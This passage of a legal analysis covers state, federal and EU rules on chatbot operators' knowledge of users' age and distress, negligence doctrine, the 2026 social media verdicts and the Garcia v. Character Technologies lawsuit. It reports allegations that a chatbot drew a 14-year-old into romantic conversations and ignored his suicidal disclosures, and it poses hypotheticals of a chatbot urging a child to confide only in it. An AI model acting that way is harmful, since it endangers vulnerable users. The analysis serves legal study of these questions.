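An operator's best defense will often be that age inference is uncertain. But the doctrine requires belief in a high probability, not certainty, so the operator cannot rely merely on the fact that no classifier is ever certain. It can defend itself by showing that the people in charge honestly thought the flags were unreliable. Under *Global-Tech*, that defense works even if they were wrong, but under the Florida draft it would fail if their mistake was unreasonable.

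## Laws that set a different test for knowing a user's age or vulnerability

A legislature can set a different test by statute and so remove the defense that managers honestly distrusted a classifier's flags. Several states have now done this for chatbots. As of July 2026, 12 states had some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

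Some earlier state laws on young people's privacy and safety had already moved away from requiring actual knowledge. In a tally that predates the chatbot laws, the Future of Privacy Forum found that six of eight general privacy laws with provisions on minors used actual knowledge, while three of four laws devoted to young people's privacy used constructive knowledge. Three of seven social media laws had no knowledge standard. Such laws typically require age verification, which gives the company actual knowledge of users' ages anyway.

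The table lists the main laws discussed below. Its entries for Oregon and Washington are based on the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

| Law | Test for duties toward minors | Start | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operator "knows" the user is a minor | January 2026 | Injured users |
| Washington HB 2225 | Actual knowledge, or a chatbot directed to children | January 2027 | Private plaintiffs, under the state's consumer protection act |
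| Oregon SB 1546 | Operator "knows or has reason to believe" the user is a minor | January 2027 | Individuals |
| California AB 1043 | Age signal from the device gives "actual knowledge" | January 2027 | Attorney general |
| California SB 1119 | Operator must determine age or protect everyone | Mostly July 2027 | Public prosecutors and harmed children |
| New York S9051-B | Operator must check age before offering certain features | January 2027 | Attorney general |

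### "Knows" and "has reason to believe"

California's SB 243 was the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots, but it covers more than products sold as companions. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines companion chatbots to include a system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs." The general-purpose chatbot in the hypothetical case probably meets this definition.

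The law gives three protections to a user the operator "knows is a minor." The operator must tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

Other duties apply regardless of what the operator knows. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

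California officials have not been clear about what "knows" means. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it as actual knowledge. A committee analysis of *SB 300*, a follow-up California State Senate bill, described a switch to "actual knowledge" as changing the threshold and expanding the law's protections. It is unclear how the switch would expand them, since ordinary knowledge is not usually a stricter test than actual knowledge.

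On either reading, the hypothetical user probably gets no break reminders. The account lists the user's age as 19, and the only contrary evidence is a classifier score of 0.82 that nobody has read. SB 243 fits the score better than COPPA does, because the law and the classifier both use 18 as the cutoff age.

Oregon's "reason to believe" test is easier to satisfy. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it to require companies to act on signals or inferences about age. A stored score of 0.82 seems to give the operator reason to believe the user is a minor, but the operator could respond that if few of its users are minors, that score may mean a probability of only about 34%, as calculated earlier. The sixth-grade homework would add little evidence because the score already reflects it.

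The phrase "reason to believe" specifies no probability, so a court would have to decide whether 34% is enough. The answer depends partly on what the law requires once a user is treated as a minor. Oregon requires disclosures and break reminders for minors, which would barely inconvenience a misidentified adult, but it also restricts reward features and content that simulates "emotional dependence." Washington's test would probably not cover this user, because the chatbot is not directed to children and the operator has only a score that no one has read.

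### Age signals from the device

From January 2027, operators will receive an age range for many of their users under California's AB 1043. According to the California State Senate's legislative analysis, *AB 1043*, the account holder must enter the birth date or age of a device's user when setting up the account. The operating system or app store then sends apps a signal that places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A developer must request the signal when someone downloads and launches its app.

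Under the 2025 text of *AB 1043*, a developer that receives a signal "shall be deemed to have actual knowledge of the age range," even if it willfully disregards the signal. The developer therefore can't argue that it didn't know the age range because only its software read the signal. This deemed knowledge also applies wherever the person uses the application, so a signal sent to a chatbot's phone app counts when the same user opens the chatbot in a browser. Someone who has only used the browser may generate no signal, because lawmakers dropped a requirement to offer signals to websites, according to Free Speech Coalition's *California AB 1043*.

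The law makes an exception when the developer has "internal clear and convincing information otherwise available to the developer" that the user's age differs from the signal. The developer may not willfully disregard that information and must treat it as the primary indicator of age. In court, clear and convincing evidence is a standard well above "more likely than not", and judges often describe it as requiring that a fact be highly probable.

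Suppose the invented user's phone identifies the user as an adult. The 0.82 score would not override that signal, because such a score could be wrong too often. The strict detector from the earlier example, whose flags are right about 89% of the time, comes much closer to overriding it. An email from the user's mother, or a saved line such as "turned 11 on Saturday" alongside weeks of consistent messages, would be stronger evidence still, because each is about one particular person.

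A harder case is an operator whose model could infer that a user is 11 but which has never used the model to estimate age. The exception covers information "available to the developer," and a plaintiff might argue that this includes an inference the model can make in a second. The better reading is probably narrower, because it is difficult to willfully disregard a finding that has not been made. The position changes if the operator runs the classifier for advertising and then ignores the result when the phone's signal indicates that the user is an adult.

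The exception can also apply when an adult uses a device registered to a child. For example, a mother may use her nine-year-old's tablet to write to the chatbot about her mortgage and her divorce. If those conversations amount to clear and convincing information that she is an adult, the operator should treat her as one.

The age signal by itself triggers few duties. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* notes that AB 1043 does not specify how a developer should respond to the age information and creates no new parental consent requirement. The signal's main effect is to give developers the knowledge of a user's age that triggers duties under other laws. A signal that a user is under 13 closely resembles the advertising flags that the FTC already treats as giving a company "actual knowledge" under COPPA, although a state cannot define that term for a federal statute.

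Violations can cost up to $2,500 per child if negligent and $7,500 if intentional, according to the Free Speech Coalition. A second law, AB 1856, amends the act's central sections. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) records that the governor approved it on September 10, 2026. The digital rights group EFF says lawmakers removed language that would have expanded the age-signal system before the bill passed.

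### Checking age first

California enacted a more demanding chatbot law, SB 1119, on the same day. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward users the operator "knows" are minors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) instead gives operators a choice between determining each user's age, using the AB 1043 signal where there is one, and applying the law's main protections for children to all users. An operator that chooses the second option may not change the parental default settings unless it has "actual knowledge the user is not a child." An operator that is unsure of a user's age must therefore keep the restrictions on, whereas under SB 243 it would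 not owe the extra duties, which applied only to known minors.

By default, a child's chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into another, with limited exceptions, and only a parent can change that setting. Sessions are limited to one hour each and two hours a day in total. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from, for example, expressing romantic interest in the child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

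For the invented user, whether these protections apply depends mostly on the phone's age signal. If the signal indicates an adult and the operator relies on it, none of them apply unless the operator has clear and convincing information to the contrary. If the signal indicates a 12-year-old, they all apply, and the age of 19 on the chatbot account is unlikely to rebut the signal.

An operator that admits children must also publish a general description of its "methodology for identifying a user likely to be a child" and what it does when it finds one. The description would give the public more information about age inference than most developers now disclose. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A harmed child can sue over certain violations, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress.

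SB 1119's repeal of the SB 243 duties has no delayed start, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws passed in 2026. The replacement safeguards become operative on July 1, 2027. In the six months between, California seems to have fewer chatbot-specific protections for known minors than it had in 2026.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), signed on October 28, 2026, uses the words "actual knowledge" but largely removes their effect. It defines a covered minor as a user the operator actually knows is under 18, then bars operators from offering "unsafe AI companion features" to any user unless they have also used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its comments on an earlier draft, that the second condition undermines the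 first.

The definition still matters for users who pass the check. If a 15-year-old gets through a selfie test and her father later tells the support desk her age, the operator has actual knowledge and must withdraw the features.

In New York, an operator can rely on a user's own claim to be a minor but not on a claim to be an adult, so it could not rely on the "19" on the invented user's account. It is less clear whether age inference would count as an age check. Until the attorney general's rules are in force, the operator must offer more than one method, and each must be reasonable and guard against circumvention. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1540*, a separate law on online platforms, lets the attorney general specify how accurate an age check must be, and the state might deal with error rates the same way here.

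The twelve categories of unsafe features include flattery, outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, and claims to be human. Covered systems include any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses," with narrow exceptions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

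One prohibition could make it harder to help a user in distress. It covers features that use information about a user's mental health that the operator acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The hypothetical user wrote about hopelessness over three weeks, so a chatbot that connected those remarks and responded to the pattern might be using a prohibited feature. A chatbot that asked, unprompted, how the user was feeling might be too. The attorney general could address this in regulations, and a court might distinguish a safety system from a companion feature, but the law's text makes no exception for safety systems.

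The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the law gives users no right to sue. Its text sets a start date of January 1, 2027, but Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) noted a news report that gave June 1.

### Tests for distress

The chatbot laws treat distress differently from age. Their duties toward suicidal users usually apply when a user expresses something specific, and the basic duty covers both adults and children. SB 243 bars a companion chatbot from engaging with anyone unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm." An earlier New York law, in force since November 2025, also requires companion operators to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation.

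A test based on a user's messages avoids the question of what the operator knew about the user's age, but someone still has to interpret the messages. "I feel hopeless," for example, does not clearly express suicidal ideation. Oregon's law also covers intent to self-harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum notes a system may have to infer. If a user keeps expressing distress, the law requires "additional intervention" but does not define it. Washington's law also covers eating disorders.

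SB 1119 sets a more specific test for children. If an operator "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The text lets operators choose, although Lecher's report described a duty to alert parents. The invented user has no linked parent, so the operator could only offer the crisis line.

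Plaintiffs have a good argument that a company "determines" that a threat exists when its classifier stores an alert, even if no employee reads it. The statute requires operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified "if the companion chatbot detects" signs of risk, which suggests that lawmakers expected software to do the detecting. A company with no detector may never determine that any threat exists, but it would still need a crisis protocol and would have to reasonably mitigate the risks to children that it identified in the safety assessment the law requires.

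### Federal bills

Several bills in Congress would change the federal test. COPPA 2.0 would extend COPPA's protections to teenagers under 17. As introduced in the Senate in 2025, it would also replace the actual knowledge standard with "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances." The Senate's 2025 version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would impose a duty of care on certain online platforms, defined knowledge the same way.

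This test is close to constructive knowledge. The operator's beliefs would matter less, and a court could infer knowledge from objective circumstances such as a stored age score or a saved note about fifth grade. The invented user's corrected score of 34% might still be too low to "fairly imply" knowledge.

The GUARD Act takes an approach closer to New York's. As introduced in October 2025, it would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and would bar minors from AI companions. A company could not defend itself by saying it didn't know a user's age because it had never checked.

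The House passed a package of children's online safety measures on June 29, 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that it differed from Senate versions of some of the same measures. On August 5, a Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA, sending it to the Senate floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that the committee advanced four proposals, covering AI chatbots among other things, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless." In late October, LaCasse still described state action as a substitute for federal action.

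Congress could also displace the state tests. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft under negotiation in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If such a law covered child safety, the difference between Oregon's "reason to believe" test and New York's age check might no longer matter.

### Rulings on the California laws

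The most relevant court rulings concern older California statutes. The state's Age-Appropriate Design Code applied to online services "likely to be accessed by children," a test based on a service's audience. Federal courts blocked its enforcement on First Amendment grounds, and Kelley Drye, in its explanation of AB 1043, described it as still enjoined. In August 2026 the legislature passed a bill to repeal and replace the part of the civil code that contains the design code, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2246* (2026).

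The second case bears directly on SB 1119, which tells an operator that cannot get an age from a device signal to use the age determination required by California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. NetChoice challenged that law, and in September 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states let most of it stand. The court found the challenge to the age-determination requirement premature, so it did not decide whether a state may require companies to find out how old their users are. EFF argues that AB 1043 is unconstitutional, partly because it would keep young people from lawful speech.

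### European law

European law relies less on what a company knew about a particular person. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because an effect is enough, a regulator does not have to prove that the company intended the distortion or knew the user's age. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

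The ban still requires exploitation, so an operator does not violate it merely by failing to notice that a user is a child. The European Commission's nonbinding guidelines from February 2025 give the example of an AI toy that keeps children interested by encouraging increasingly risky challenges. If the invented operator's chatbot exploited the user's hopelessness to keep them talking, and serious harm was likely, the ban could apply because of the user's age. An adult in the same state might not be protected, since temporary despair is neither a disability nor a social or economic situation.

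EU consumer law bases its test on what a trader could reasonably foresee. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects clearly identifiable groups who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity," if the trader "could reasonably be expected to foresee" that vulnerability. When a practice is likely to distort the economic behavior only of such a group, authorities judge it by its effect on the group's average member. The Commission's 2021 guidance adds that vulnerability can depend on context, particularly online.

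Statistical knowledge matters far more under this test than under COPPA. An operator that knows 20,000 of its million users are children can foresee that a sales message aimed at lonely sixth-graders will reach some of them, even if it cannot identify any of them. But the directive covers only commercial practices, so it could apply to a chatbot that urges a despairing child to buy a subscription, but probably not to one that only gives the child a bad answer.

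In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not block users even when they said they were minors. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for violations that included the lack of effective age checks. The authority acted under the EU's general data protection law, which requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data whether or not it knows the user's age.

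## Negligence: whether being able to know creates a duty of care

A person harmed by a chatbot can sue for negligence even if no statute covers chatbots. The plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone at the company knew who was typing, only that the company should have known. A score that no one read may not matter under COPPA, but it could therefore be important evidence in a negligence suit. However, knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to act on it, and people who could easily have prevented an injury have often had no legal duty to do so.

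### Four elements, and what knowledge does in each

A plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

The judge decides whether the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care to protect people like the plaintiff from this kind of harm. That decision depends partly on whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than this plaintiff's particular injury. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles Superior Court ruling on lawsuits by young social media users, Judge Carolyn Kuhl quoted the California Supreme Court's instruction to ask whether a category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause the kind of harm at issue. For example, an operator that knows 20,000 of its million users are under 13 can foresee that its chatbot will talk to unhappy children.

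The jury usually decides breach, meaning whether the defendant took reasonable care. What the operator knew or could have learned about the individual user matters much more here. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats a defendant's unusual skills and knowledge as circumstances to consider in judging whether it took reasonable care. An operator with an accurate age classifier therefore can't ask the jury to compare it with a company that has none. A standard California jury instruction also requires adults to be more careful with children than with other adults, so signs that a user is 11 can raise the level of care the jury expects.

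To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the defendant's carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. Foreseeability can affect whether the law holds an operator responsible for an injury, although the operator's knowledge does not change what caused it.

The element of damage does not depend on knowledge, but the kind of damage can matter. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defense side, describes a December 2025 decision that dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York law requires physical injury for product liability. In the California litigation, Kuhl noted that the plaintiffs alleged physical harms such as anorexia and self-harm as well as emotional distress.

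### Creating a risk and failing to rescue

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), realizing that someone needs help "does not of itself impose" a duty to give it. The *Restatement* gives the example of a man who sees a blind stranger about to step in front of a car and stays silent. The man is not liable, even though he could have stopped the stranger with a word, without slowing his own walk.

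If the man's actual knowledge creates no duty, an operator's mere ability to find something out cannot create one either. Anyone who argues that the operator has a duty must give another reason for it.

A duty of care usually arises because the defendant created the danger. Under the Third Restatement, people ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm. California's Civil Code similarly makes everyone responsible, by default, for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property or themselves.

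Two California decisions about technology companies illustrate the difference. According to the Los Angeles Superior Court ruling, Bird rented out electric scooters through an app that let the company locate them and check whether riders had parked them properly. A pedestrian tripped over a scooter just after twilight, and the Court of Appeal held that her allegations were enough to establish a duty. Bird's ability to monitor its scooters helped show what it could have done, but the duty arose because Bird had put the scooters on the street.

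In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's video-calling app crashed into a family's car. Apple had patented a way for a phone to detect that its user was driving and lock some functions, but had not built it into the driver's phone. The court held that Apple owed the family no duty of care, despite its ability to detect the danger, and that its conduct was not a proximate cause of the crash.

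A plaintiff may lose even if the company knew who was vulnerable. The social media companies cited a federal appeals decision under Indiana law in which a casino was not liable for failing to evict a gambler who had asked it to exclude him. Kuhl found the case irrelevant, partly because nobody had alleged that the casino manipulated the gambler into staying.

### Which of these does a chatbot do?

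Suppose the user who wrote about hopelessness is 11 years old, and the chatbot tells her that her parents will never understand and that she should confide only in it. The operator's product would then have added to the danger, and a claim over that reply would rest on the ordinary duty not to injure people through one's own conduct. If she had instead typed her thoughts into a notes app that merely stored them, the app's maker would look much more like the silent bystander.

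The harder case is a chatbot that helps with the fractions but ignores the remark about hopelessness. The operator can argue that the chatbot did not cause the child's despair and left the child no worse off. The child's family can answer that the operator offered a product that invites people to confide in it, so ignoring what they confide is a careless way to run it. Failing to brake is also an omission, but courts treat it as careless driving, not as a failure to rescue the pedestrian.

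The family's argument works better against a companion chatbot that has encouraged a child to confide in it for three weeks than against a coding assistant that receives one sad remark. It also works better for a complaint that the chatbot should have answered differently, because that concerns the operator's own conduct. A complaint that the operator should have telephoned the child's mother is much closer to a demand for rescue, and may need another legal basis.

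A special relationship can create a duty of care. The Third Restatement's list of these relationships includes schools and their students, innkeepers and their guests, and jailers and the people in their custody. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom. The court looked for relationships in which one party depends on the other for protection and the other has more control over the danger.

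A child may depend heavily on a companion chatbot, and only the operator can change how it responds. But the operator has no custody of the child and cannot see what is happening in her bedroom. In *Tarasoff*, the best-known extension of special-relationship duties, the court held that psychotherapists have a duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. Those psychotherapists were trained professionals treating someone they had met. Kuhl did not decide whether social media companies had a special relationship with their young users, because she found a duty based on the companies' own conduct.

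A duty to protect must rest on a special relationship or some basis other than foreseeability. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), teenage athletes sued over sexual abuse by their coach. The California Supreme Court held that policy factors such as foreseeability can limit a duty to protect but cannot create one. The U.S. Olympic Committee owed the athletes no duty to prevent the abuse because it had no special relationship with them or the coach.

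### When monitoring becomes a promise of care

A company can also take on a duty voluntarily. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which a vessel ran aground after a lighthouse's light went out. The Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn that it was out.

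Under the Third Restatement, a duty of reasonable care can apply to anyone who provides a service that they know or should know reduces another person's risk of physical harm. The duty applies if carelessness would leave that person in more danger than having no service, or if someone relies on the service.

Parents may rely on alerts about their children as sailors rely on a lighthouse. Suppose a mother links her account to her son's because the operator has told her it will notify her of signs of suicidal thoughts. She stops checking his phone, and an alert arrives three days late. Because she relied on the alerts, her son may be less safe than if the operator had never offered them. The operator could respond that it had warned her the alerts were unreliable, which would make her reliance less reasonable.

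By contrast, a classifier that scans chats for distress only to produce monthly statistics probably creates no such duty. Users and parents don't know about it, so they can't rely on it, and it leaves nobody worse off. Even where a duty exists, an operator that promises alerts about suicide has not necessarily undertaken to detect mania. The operator can generally end the service if doing so doesn't leave people worse off, which for the mother would mean telling her that the alerts have stopped.

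Plaintiffs suing AI companies have argued more broadly that the companies assumed a duty to protect users by setting up safety teams and publicly emphasizing user well-being, according to Arnold & Porter. The firm expects such claims to depend on how specific the company's statements were and whether anyone relied on them. That seems right under the Restatement, since people can't easily rely on a safety team they don't know about. In the social media litigation, Kuhl dismissed the plaintiffs' separate negligent undertaking claim but let their ordinary negligence claim continue.

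### The Rowland factors and the 2023 ruling

California courts can limit the duty of care for policy reasons even when the defendant's own conduct creates the risk. They use factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest cut his hand on a cracked faucet handle that his host knew about. Three factors concern foreseeability: whether the harm was foreseeable, how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury, and how closely the conduct is connected to the injury. The others are moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance.

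In October 2023, Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court applied these factors to Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The plaintiffs alleged that features such as endless scrolling and constant notifications had addicted them as minors and led to depression, eating disorders and self-harm. The companies filed a demurrer, so Kuhl had to assume the allegations were true.

Kuhl first rejected the product liability claims. Courts usually judge such claims by what ordinary consumers expect of a product or by whether a design's benefits outweigh its risks, and she thought both tests depend on the product being static. A social media feed changes in response to each user. A grandmother looking for family photos and a business looking for customers also expect different things from it. Kuhl thought negligence was a better fit because it focuses on what the companies did. Chatbots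 also respond differently to each user, so a judge could prefer negligence in a chatbot case for the same reason.

Kuhl held that the companies had a duty not to harm users through the design or operation of their platforms, and she found no reason to limit it. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies intended minors to use the platforms heavily and knew from their own research that heavy use could damage minors' health. Moral blame weighed against the companies because they had allegedly failed to take available steps to reduce the harm, and because they had total control over platforms that unsophisticated minors used. The companies had not shown that the risk was uninsurable.

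They also argued that a duty to prevent addiction would have no limit. Kuhl answered that the claims concerned manipulation of minors, a narrower issue than a duty to protect everyone from spending too long online.

Under this analysis, an operator's ability to infer age would make blame easier to establish, since the operator could have protected a child with little effort, and would weaken any argument that the burden was too heavy. But in California, these points only help to defeat an exemption from a duty that already exists.

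The factors can also favor a defendant even when the harm is foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an employer could foresee workers carrying COVID-19 home to their families, but it found no duty to those families, largely because of the burden a duty would place on businesses and the courts. An AI company might similarly argue that a duty to respond to every sign of sadness would push it to monitor everyone or stop offering emotional conversation. That argument would be much less persuasive against a duty not to encourage a child's despair.

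### What reasonable care costs

Once a duty exists, cheap and accurate detection can make it easier to prove breach. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man who should have been aboard was away. Judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving the barge unattended was negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of taking a precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, the relevant probability is the amount by which it does so.

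Take the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, whose classifier flags 16,000 children and 49,000 other people at a loose threshold, but 8,000 children and 980 others at a strict one. Suppose each child has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious injury to which the chatbot would contribute, and that putting the child in a protected mode halves this chance. If the average loss is $5 million, protecting one child avoids an expected loss of $250 a year:

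(1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × $5,000,000 = $250

Running the classifier costs $200,000 a year. Each false flag costs $20, including the adult's irritation, the time spent on verification and the operator's support costs.

| Per year | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | $4,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Running the classifier | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of false flags | $980,000 | $19,600 |
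| Total burden | $1,180,000 | $219,600 |

Both thresholds pass the test, so on these numbers it would be negligent to have no detection at all. Reasonable care would require the loose threshold, even though the strict one has a better ratio of benefit to cost, because moving from strict to loose avoids another $2 million in expected losses and adds only $960,400 in costs.

The answer changes if the operator closes flagged accounts instead of filtering their content. Suppose each mistake then costs $200 and closure prevents no more harm than filtering, because children can open new accounts. The burden at the loose threshold rises to $10 million, above the $4 million in avoided losses. The strict threshold, with a burden of $396,000, is still worthwhile.

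Accuracy and price also matter. If the loose classifier wrongly flagged 20% of other users instead of 5%, false flags at $20 each would bring the burden to $4.12 million, and the operator could reasonably decline to use the classifier. The same would be true if employees had to read the chats at $5 an account, because reading a million accounts would cost $5 million even before counting mistakes. A precaution that was too expensive to be reasonable when people had to do the work may therefore become reasonable once software can do it.

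No court could estimate these numbers with much confidence. The chance that a chatbot will contribute to an injury is especially uncertain, and a tenfold change in it would reverse some of the results. Juries usually receive no formula and decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, though the Third Restatement lists the same considerations: the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions. The formula also does not establish a duty, since the bystander had no duty to warn the blind stranger even though the warning would have taken only one word.

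### The social media trials of 2026

The first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, and on March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent.

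In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jurors found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was probably dangerous to minors who used it in predictable ways, and that it failed to warn adequately. They gave the same answers on the form for YouTube.

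None of the questions was about whether either company knew that K.G.M. herself was a child. It was enough that minors would foreseeably use the platforms and that the companies should have known of the danger to them. The operator of a chatbot whose design is dangerous to children in general might therefore be liable even if it inferred nothing about the child it injured. Evidence that the operator could identify that child would strengthen the case by showing that it could have protected the child without restricting everyone else.

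According to Good Morning America (2026), ten jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question and two disagreed. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports $3 million in compensatory damages, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

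On June 9, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she rejected a defense based on Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. She reasoned that the law does not cover the companies' design choices, and that the court had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. Design and content may be harder to separate in a chatbot case, because the harmful content may be a reply that the operator's own model wrote.

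Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). An appeals court could still reject Kuhl's view of the duty or of Section 230.

The second Los Angeles trial was to combine the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., who blamed social media for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. It produced no finding on negligence. The teenagers settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that Snap reached an agreement with them during jury selection.

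The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ruled against Meta and set a penalty of $375 million. The state brought that enforcement case, and it offers little guidance on what a company owes an injured user in negligence. NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that in August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people.

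### Suicide and the chain of causation

K.G.M. sued over harm to her own mental health. Families of users who died by suicide face an additional obstacle, because courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's negligence and the death, even if the negligence contributed to the person's despair.

Courts have developed several exceptions. Under the Second Restatement, a negligent defendant can be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that left the person unable to understand the act of suicide or resist the impulse. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court accepted this exception and added a second, under which a defendant who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable if that distress is a substantial factor in the suicide. A third applies to hospitals, jails and others with a duty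 to prevent a person's suicide, since excusing them because the suicide occurred would undermine that duty.

The Third Restatement explains the third exception with the more general principle that a defendant is responsible for the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct negligent. If a chatbot's replies were careless because they could encourage a suicidal user, suicide is within that risk and should not break the chain of causation. A suicide would be much harder to connect to carelessness that exposed the user's billing details.

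Inference helps a family with some of these arguments. A stored alert that a user was in acute danger is good evidence that suicide was foreseeable, and continuing to send the same kind of replies after the alert would look more blameworthy. Inference helps much less with the irresistible-impulse exception, which depends on the user's state of mind and its cause. An alert also does not prove that the operator intended to cause distress.

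Earlier cases about media and suicide are of limited help to operators. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California court rejected a claim over music that a young man had listened to before his death. According to the Los Angeles Superior Court ruling, the *McCollum* court found that the First Amendment barred the suit and that the plaintiffs had not established foreseeability. The musicians recorded the same songs for every listener and knew nothing about him, whereas a chatbot composes its reply for one user, sometimes after that user has described wanting to die.

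Causation may still be difficult to prove. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects negligence claims in cases such as *Raine v. OpenAI* to depend on it. Operators are likely to point to earlier mental illness and other events in the user's life, though a plaintiff need not show that the chatbot was the only cause.

A family that blames an operator for failing to act must also show that acting would probably have helped. If the operator ignored an alert two weeks before a child's death, the family can argue that a parent, if warned, would have had time to find treatment. But if the first warning sign came minutes before the death, even a perfect detector might have made no difference.

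## Lawsuits over minors who used AI companions and chatbots

Families have sued several chatbot developers over harm to children, including deaths by suicide. Some allege that the company's software had already detected the danger. None of the cases described here is known to have reached a verdict, so most of what follows is allegation. The main exception is an early Florida ruling, in which the judge assumed the allegations were true.

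### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court that October. The defendants were Character Technologies, which ran the service; its two founders; and Google, which she accused of helping to build the product. Her claims included product liability, negligence and deceptive practices.

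Garcia alleged that chatbots playing fictional characters had drawn her son into romantic and sexual conversations. According to her complaint, he told one chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and it stayed in character and alerted nobody. She alleged more broadly that the company had offered children an app designed to seem human without confirming users' ages, so her case did not depend on showing that an employee knew her son was 14.

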